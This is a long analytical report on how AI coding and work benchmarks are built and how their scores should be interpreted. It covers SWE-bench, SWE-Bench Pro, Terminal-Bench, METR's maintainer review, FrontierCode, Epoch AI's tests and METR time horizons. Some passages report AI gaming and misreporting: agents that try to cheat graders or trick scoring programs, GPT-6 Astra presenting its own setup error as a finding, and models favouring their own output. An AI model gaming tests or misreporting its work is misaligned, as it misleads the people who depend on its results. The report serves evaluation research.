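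Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% raises the same suspicion. The model failed about 23 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the names a Django developer would choose, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too harsh. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and until someone finds out, differences between models near the top of the table mean little.

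### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) designed it to fix several of these weaknesses. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. It excludes tasks that need only the smallest changes, and the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files.

To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They hope AI companies will avoid training on such code for legal reasons. Because the licences can't prevent this training, they also bought 18 private code repositories from startups for a commercial set of 276 tasks. They publish 731 tasks and keep another 858 secret to check later whether models have become over-prepared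 for the public ones.

To make the tests fairer, Deng and colleagues had people add a list of requirements to each issue and, where needed, the exact names of the functions that the tests expect. This would have allowed the solutions that failed because they lacked `get_annotation` to pass. It also gives the agent more detailed instructions than many developers ever get. They acknowledge that their scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one.

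In the first results, the best models solved a smaller share of the commercial tasks than of the public ones. GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. This may be because models could not have memorised the commercial code, which is private, or because that code is harder. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting a score of 80.3% on the public set for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI describes this as a rise from 23.3% in eight months, but not all of the rise came from better models. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score, and the current table in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the same model at 41.8%. Scale capped cost and allowed at most 50 turns in its older tests, but allowed 250 turns with no cost cap in most of the newer ones. The looser limits probably explain most of GPT-5's gain. Measured from 41.8%, the rise to 80.3%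 is 38.5 points instead of 57. The highest score in Scale's table is 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, but the table doesn't include Mythos 5, so the gap between 61.5% and 80.3% reflects differences in both model and harness.

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these with access to each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

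| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | about 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Faulty share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |
| Claude Mythos 5's score, June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

As before, some tests enforced details that the prompt had left out, despite the added requirements, and some prompts pointed the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. But OpenAI also found tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Strict tests lower scores and lax tests raise them, so removing 30% of the tasks from the total would not correct a score. A model that scores 80.3% fails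 144 of the 731 tasks, which is fewer than either count of broken tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones.

OpenAI attributes flaws in these benchmarks to their source material, issues and pull requests. The people who write these can ask each other what they meant, and the tests in a pull request check the change its author had in mind. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch for testing models.

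### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench automatically grades AI agents on tasks in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Volunteers write the tasks by hand. Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment with the necessary files), a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. The tests check the result, so the agent can use any method to reach it.

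The first release of Terminal-Bench, in 2025, had 80 tasks. One was to build the Linux kernel from source code. Another was to fit a curve to two known peaks in a light spectrum, but the file gave wavelengths in nanometres instead of the usual unit. The launch post describes an agent that looked for the peaks in the wrong place and got absurd numbers. It announced a sanity check on the results but still didn't notice the problem.

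Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, from 2026, has 74 harder tasks in seven fields. Some tasks go beyond programming, such as producing music scores and engineering drawings. Experts check that the tests match the instructions, and the team also runs an agent that tries to cheat. When an agent finishes, the harness copies its output into a second container for grading, which prevents many ways of tampering with the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 34.4%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 33.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on the newer version 4.0, so the 34.4% score comes from an earlier generation of models.

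Hand-written tasks have faults as well. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because solutions were available online. This risk is part of the design, since agents have internet access and are only told not to look for answers. The team also raised the time limit to eight hours for every task because some agents had failed only by running out of time. Regular repairs are an advantage over SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks stayed in use for years with their faults, but agents must be rerun on each major version before their scores can be compared.

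The complaint that the tasks are the wrong ones is harder to answer. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that benchmarks of this type often diverge from what developers do in a terminal, so a high score may be weak evidence that a model can do routine work. Choosing tasks because the best models fail them widens this gap, since it removes ordinary chores first.

### What a pass rate supports

Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The model was the same both times, so neither score measures the share of terminal work it can do. At most, the second score shows that Fable 5, running in the Claude Code harness, passed the tests in 33.8% of its attempts at 74 specific tasks, at a known cost and without human help.

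Interpreting a benchmark score requires knowing who reported it, how much the run cost, what the tests checked and which issues were included. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% in Anthropic's figures and 78.9% in the Terminal-Bench team's. Cost matters to a buyer even when scores are equal, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 for about 40% less money. Code can pass the tests without solving the problem, as the lax tests in SWE-Bench Pro showed. Code that solves the problem may still not be good enough for a maintainer to merge, which is the standard that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to apply. A company that wants to know how an agent would do on its own code needs some reason to think that its issues resemble the benchmark's, which in SWE-bench Verified are short, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects.

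Scores measured without human help can understate how useful an agent is. A developer working with an agent could tell it in a few seconds that the function should be called `get_annotation`, or that the spectrum is in nanometres. Most of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are refusals and answers that exceed a length limit. The benchmark counts all of them as failures, but a person could get around some by rewording the request or splitting it in two.

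The time a developer saves can depend heavily on how long the agent's failures take to fix. In the hour-long task from the first section, asking the agent and reviewing its work take 25 minutes. Suppose the agent succeeds 34% of the time. If every failure means doing the task by hand, the expected time is 25 + 0.66 × 60, or about 65 minutes, which is longer than working without the agent. If a typical failure needs only a ten-minute repair, the expected time is 25 + 0.66 × 10, or about 32 minutes, so the agent nearly halves the time.

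Pass rates do not measure how often failures are that easy to repair. Jimenez and colleagues' first experiments provide limited evidence. Claude 2's success rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8% when it received the files that the human fix had changed, and to 5.9% when the researchers also hid most of the code that the fix had left alone. Showing the model where to look therefore tripled its success rate, but it still failed on 94% of the tasks. Someone also had to know where the fault was to provide that help, and finding a fault is often most of the work of fixing it. A developer must also notice that something went wrong, and a scientist who trusted the agent's sanity check would have accepted the absurd numbers.

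## Tests graded by maintainers and other experts

A project's tests check only the cases that somebody thought to test. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also considers whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone, because the project's developers will have to work with it for years. In March 2026 METR published a direct comparison of these two standards. It asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge patches that AI agents had written for the benchmark.

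### METR's review of 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a tool for running tests). Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

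Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state before the fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. The maintainers could not run the project's tests, so METR told them that the patches had already passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI because a human contributor would normally have to supply some.

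Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its normalised score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. Patches that failed the automated grader count as rejected.

On average, the automated grader's pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the normalised acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The five models passed the tests on roughly 56% of the issues, and the normalised acceptance rate was about 32%. Maintainers would therefore have rejected close to half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency. Without that allowance, the gap between the two rates was 34.9 points.

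The baseline comes from 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. If the true baseline were 54%, two standard errors lower, the models' normalised acceptance rate would rise to about 38% and the gap would shrink to about 17 points. The gap is therefore well established, though its exact size is uncertain.

Another possible weakness is the assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject good solutions. METR checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the grader had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. However, METR's patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The true rate of wrongly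 rejected patches probably lies between the two findings, and a rate higher than METR's would narrow the gap.

### Why maintainers said no

Some rejected patches had only code quality problems, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the issue.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the automated grader almost as often as Sonnet 4.5, with 61 patches against 63 in the review, but its code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

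Some of these faults are much quicker to fix than others, so METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, as a percentage, and counted every patch rated above 80% as a success. The models still scored only about half of what the automated grader gave them, so minor faults can't explain most of the gap.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated grader and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are rough because most issues in the benchmark take a similar amount of time to fix.

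### Whether the gap is growing

Newer models did better by both standards, but normalised acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. If that difference is real, anyone who forecasts usefulness from pass rates will overestimate it by more each year. The evidence for the difference is weak. Its standard error is 5.5 points, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

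The difference also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that had led the benchmark at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap also varied by project, widening by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but appearing to narrow in scikit-learn.

The figures without normalisation exaggerate the difference, although they look more convincing, at 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6. A reviewer who rejects a third of good patches also hides a third of any improvement in them. METR draws a firm conclusion only about the level of the gap.

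### One attempt and no feedback

The models in METR's study had one attempt at each issue and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor would usually read the comments, correct the patch and submit it again. METR therefore does not claim that the agents are unable to pass review, and it expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The study also used a single harness and old issues whose merged fixes a maintainer might recognise. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models.

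In August 2025, METR had made a smaller comparison of algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs tests, and holistic scoring, in which a person reads the whole change and decides whether the project could use it. It used 18 harder tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded 38% of the time under algorithmic scoring, but none of its work was ready to merge under holistic scoring.

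The two METR studies differ too much to compare their numbers directly. In the earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed the code and knew that an AI had written it. The tasks were also much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

Size alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose a reviewer has a 95% chance of being satisfied with any 17 lines. A 500-line change contains about 29 such pieces, and if they are independent, the chance that the reviewer is satisfied with all of them is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. Real faults are not independent, but a long change still gives a reviewer more to object to.

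### How FrontierCode turns the question into a grade

Asking maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers write down their standards once so that software can apply them repeatedly. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers built the first version's 150 tasks from projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours.

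For every task, the maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. FrontierCode checks the criteria in several ways.

| Question about the change | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does it solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the agent's choice of names |
| Does it build cleanly and leave existing functions working? | Commands that must finish without an error |
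| Did the agent write useful tests? | The agent's tests must fail on the old code |
| Does it stay within the task? | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
| Does it follow the project's conventions? | A language model compares the change with a written criterion |

The adapted tests should prevent failures like the `get_annotation` one in SWE-bench Verified.

Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails them. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose an agent makes two attempts, and one fails a blocker while the other passes every blocker and earns 80% of the weight. The agent's pass rate is 50% and its average score is 40%. The average score cannot exceed the pass rate, because a passing attempt earns at most 100%.

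One task, from the C++ project jsonschema, requires the agent to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the code. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text, but this is a blocker under the rubric because if somebody later changed where the helper prints, only the first line would move.

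The maintainer's objection is reasonable, but a score of zero makes the attempt look worthless. In an ordinary review, the maintainer could leave one comment and the agent could probably fix the problem in a minute. Like METR's acceptance rate, the FrontierCode score measures work done without feedback.

A fixed rubric can also contain mistakes. To find them, the task's author writes bad solutions designed to pass, then a valid but unusual solution that should pass. The author also writes four solutions meant to earn different scores, to check whether the rubric ranks them sensibly. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

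### Scores on FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The new tasks also put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should find and fix both. The prompts don't state such requirements, whereas SWE-Bench Pro gives detailed instructions.

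| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

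The top two models scored about 10 points lower on version 2.0 than on the old version, while the others dropped by 19 to 27 points. Models that had scored similarly on the old version therefore differed considerably when the tasks were larger and the prompts left more to infer. Because scores can't exceed pass rates, Claude Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

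Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and develops SWE-2, one of the models in the table, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% on version 1.1 as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost. But the same announcement lists Terminal-Bench 4 scores of 27.3% for SWE-2 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Despite Cognition's commercial interest, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models in the table on version 2.0.

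Outsiders can't easily check the grading. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which also prevents other researchers from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI rates FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" in its benchmark catalogue.

FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than that of real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the original had missed. Some human code that maintainers merged might therefore fail the rubric. METR could correct for this kind of strictness because it had a human baseline of 68%. *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no score for human contributors, so readers can't tell how close 45.5% is to a good contributor's score.

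### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI applied an employer's standard to a wider range of work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including building interactive data tools, designing charts, planning research and writing short reports (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

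Graders marked the work against a rubric of what Epoch expects from its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They stress that Epoch would have rejected or sent back for revision every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

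The kind of error matters more than the percentage. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the final report could have been misled, and checking for such errors takes an expert's time. Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement.

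Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, yet the two are nearly tied on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern in METR's study, with similar results on automated tests but clearly different results under expert review.

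The 17 points deserve some caution because the test has only 11 tasks. They are equally weighted, so one task going from complete failure to complete success would move the average by 9 points. The percentages also can't be converted into hours saved, because a model may meet the easy criteria and miss the hard ones, which could take most of the time.

Epoch's averages of 65% and 82% also understate how well models do across everything its staff might give them, because the remaining tasks are the ones that models still fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a rare case of an employer changing how it works after a model reached the required standard.

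### How far graders agree

If competent reviewers often disagree, a score depends partly on who did the grading. In METR's baseline, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged, which gives some idea of how often reviewers disagree. Changed standards and missing test results may explain some of the rejections. The maintainers were more consistent about quality, rating around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about whether nearly finished patches were ready to merge.

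Language models are cheaper graders than people, but they have been poor substitutes on open questions of taste. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen models could predict which of two AI-written pieces of code a developer had preferred. The developers' choices were recorded during code completion in an editor, edits made on request and chat discussions about code. Guessing would be right half the time.

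The best model in each situation beat guessing by only 6 to 18 percentage points, and even these figures overstate how well the models did. Mittal and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. For this comparison, they excluded every pair on which the model changed its choice, even though such a change shows that the model was responding to something other than the code. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 68% of the remaining code completions, but on only 56% of all of them.

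People did better, though they were far from unanimous. When several annotators judged the same pairs, their majority choice matched the original developer's in 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. Each situation had only 30 pairs, so these percentages could easily be off by 15 points. They still suggest that neither people nor models could perfectly predict a developer's preferences from the code alone.

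The models' judgments also differed systematically from those of developers. In chats, they favored longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. For code completions, they gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. A company that used such a grader to train or choose an agent could end up with wordier answers that its developers liked less.

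These results apply only partly to FrontierCode. Its model graders judge a change against a criterion that a maintainer wrote for that task, which is easier than guessing an unknown developer's taste. The 13 models are also from 2025 or earlier. But in Epoch's November test, Hong found that more recent models preferred their own output to better work by humans, a bias that a better rubric may not remove. An agent that grades its own pull requests could therefore give high marks to code that a company's maintainers would send back.

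## Trend lines built on the length of tasks

Percentages from different benchmarks don't share a scale, and even two versions of Terminal-Bench gave Claude Fable 5 very different scores. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every task by the time a skilled person needs to do it, so models from 2019 and 2026 can appear on one chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits that chart with helping to build support for a slowdown in AI development.

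### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by timing people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe the original collection of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five give an idea of the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
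| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

METR pays outside professionals, called baseliners, to attempt most of the longer tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.

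An agent then attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six in more recent ones. A program scores each run, and METR converts partial scores to pass or fail, using human performance as the pass mark. Staff also check suspicious runs in case the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

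P = 1/(1 + exp(−*β* × *d*)).

Here *d* is how many times a task's length must double to reach the model's horizon, and *β* controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *d* is 0 and P is 50%. A program searches for the values of the horizon and *β* that best match the agent's record of passes and fails. Each task in a group of similar tasks counts for less, so a family of 16 crossword puzzles would carry only four times the weight of a single unrelated task.

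Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *β* is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the model's chance of completing it is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%.

| Human time | Doublings shorter than the horizon, *d* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |

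The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. For 80%, exp(−0.6 × *d*) must equal 1/4, so *d* is about 2.3, and a task 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours takes 48 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches the typical gap in the 2025 study. For 99%, the curve gives just over a minute, but that number is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

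The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the best horizon goes from one hour to four in 14 months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is seven months. The horizon estimates don't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, nothing in the method forces the points to lie on a rising line.

### The estimates so far

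In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the best model's horizon had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks once METR had added the 2025 models. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131 with the new tasks, and for those released since 2024 it was 89. A horizon that doubles every 212 days grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days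 grows about 17-fold.

The next models surprised even people who follow the chart closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated.

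METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, use a revised collection with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year.

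| Date | Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | |

The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so the table is poor evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model. The tasks also changed between the measurements of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, which makes the size of the difference between those two models hard to interpret.

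### Why the intervals widened

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval.

A horizon estimate depends most on tasks about as long as the horizon or longer, where the model starts to fail. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and none took more than 30. If a model's true success rate on 16-hour tasks is 50% and it attempts five of them once each, it has a 19% chance of solving four or more by luck. With 50 such tasks, its chance of solving at least 80% would be less than 1 in 80,000. If these tasks alone determined the curve and *β* were 0.6, an observed success rate of 80% instead of 50% would raise the estimated horizon from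 16 hours to 79.

Shorter tasks can set only a lower limit on a model's horizon. A model that passes nearly every four-hour task can't have a two-hour horizon, but there were no week-long tasks to rule out a horizon of 55 hours. That is why Mythos Preview's interval extends from about half the estimate to more than three times the estimate. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR went from 14 to 31 of them, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

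When data are thin, the choice of curve also matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to drop to 50%. Replacing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR had also found a mistake in its calculation, a term that penalised steep curves, and correcting it in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

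### The cost of timing people on long tasks

Adding more long tasks is the obvious remedy, but people have to do them first. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Many attempts failed, and on the largest group of tasks, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes.

Thirty new tasks of 40 hours each, with four attempts per task, would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice as long as the entire original effort. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that comes to $480,000, not including the cost of writing and testing the tasks. If people fail as often as they did before, getting four successes would take six or seven attempts. The study also excluded attempts that used disallowed AI tools, and skilled engineers willing to work without them for a week are probably hard to find.

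METR relies mostly on estimates of how long people take to complete long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, only five of the 31 long tasks had human times, one fewer than in the smaller original collection. When a task has no usable time, a researcher estimates one, sometimes with an expert's help. Using tasks that had both a measured time and an estimate, METR found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The factor is about three for a single timed attempt, and averaging four attempts would reduce it to about 1.65.

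Noise of this size also biases the results. The tasks with the longest estimated times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so some of the "20-hour" tasks are probably shorter. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%, so the long horizons don't depend on a few wildly overestimated tasks.

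### Tasks that a program can grade

Much real work lacks the clear instructions and automated graders of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

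METR therefore accepts that horizons are shorter on messier work, but argues that the trend still holds. Between 2023 and early 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both messier and cleaner tasks. If messiness shortens horizons by a constant factor, progress on messy tasks comes later but at the same rate. For example, if models can only do messy tasks an eighth as long as the clean ones they can do, they are three doublings behind on messy work, or about 21 months at the original pace and 11 at the latest one. This defence is sound for the tasks METR tested, but none of them was as messy as writing a research paper.

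The way companies train models could widen the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has worked best where a program can check success (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising MIT Technology Review). Programs can check METR's tasks, so horizons could rise faster than models' ability to do work that is hard to grade. As the previous section described, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was far shorter when maintainers judged its code than when tests did.

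METR responded in its November update by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support the objection about the level of ability, but a single round can't show whether the gap is growing.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that it is, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. Naam puts the best 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. The comparison has a serious weakness, because the 26.7 hours were not measured by METR but extrapolated from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. When Naam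 compares the same models on both sides, the ratio for OpenAI drops to 33. Even if that ratio is several times too high, the remaining gap would be large and in the direction that METR's messiness scores would predict. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one, but the data cover only June to October, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

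### Baseliners who are new to the code

Contractors who are new to a project need time to learn their way around it. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A four-hour horizon in contractor time could therefore correspond to work that a maintainer does in 13 to 48 minutes. METR accepts this, which is why it uses a new hire or freelancer as the comparison.

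People's motivation may matter as well. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines the horizon as the task length at which the success curves of humans and the AI cross. On METR's data, this gives Claude Opus 4.5 the absurd figure in the title, which is more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure drops to 35.9 minutes. METR's own definition is much less sensitive to such changes because it doesn't depend on where two nearly parallel curves meet. But the example shows that the existing data provide little evidence about whether AI has overtaken people on long tasks.

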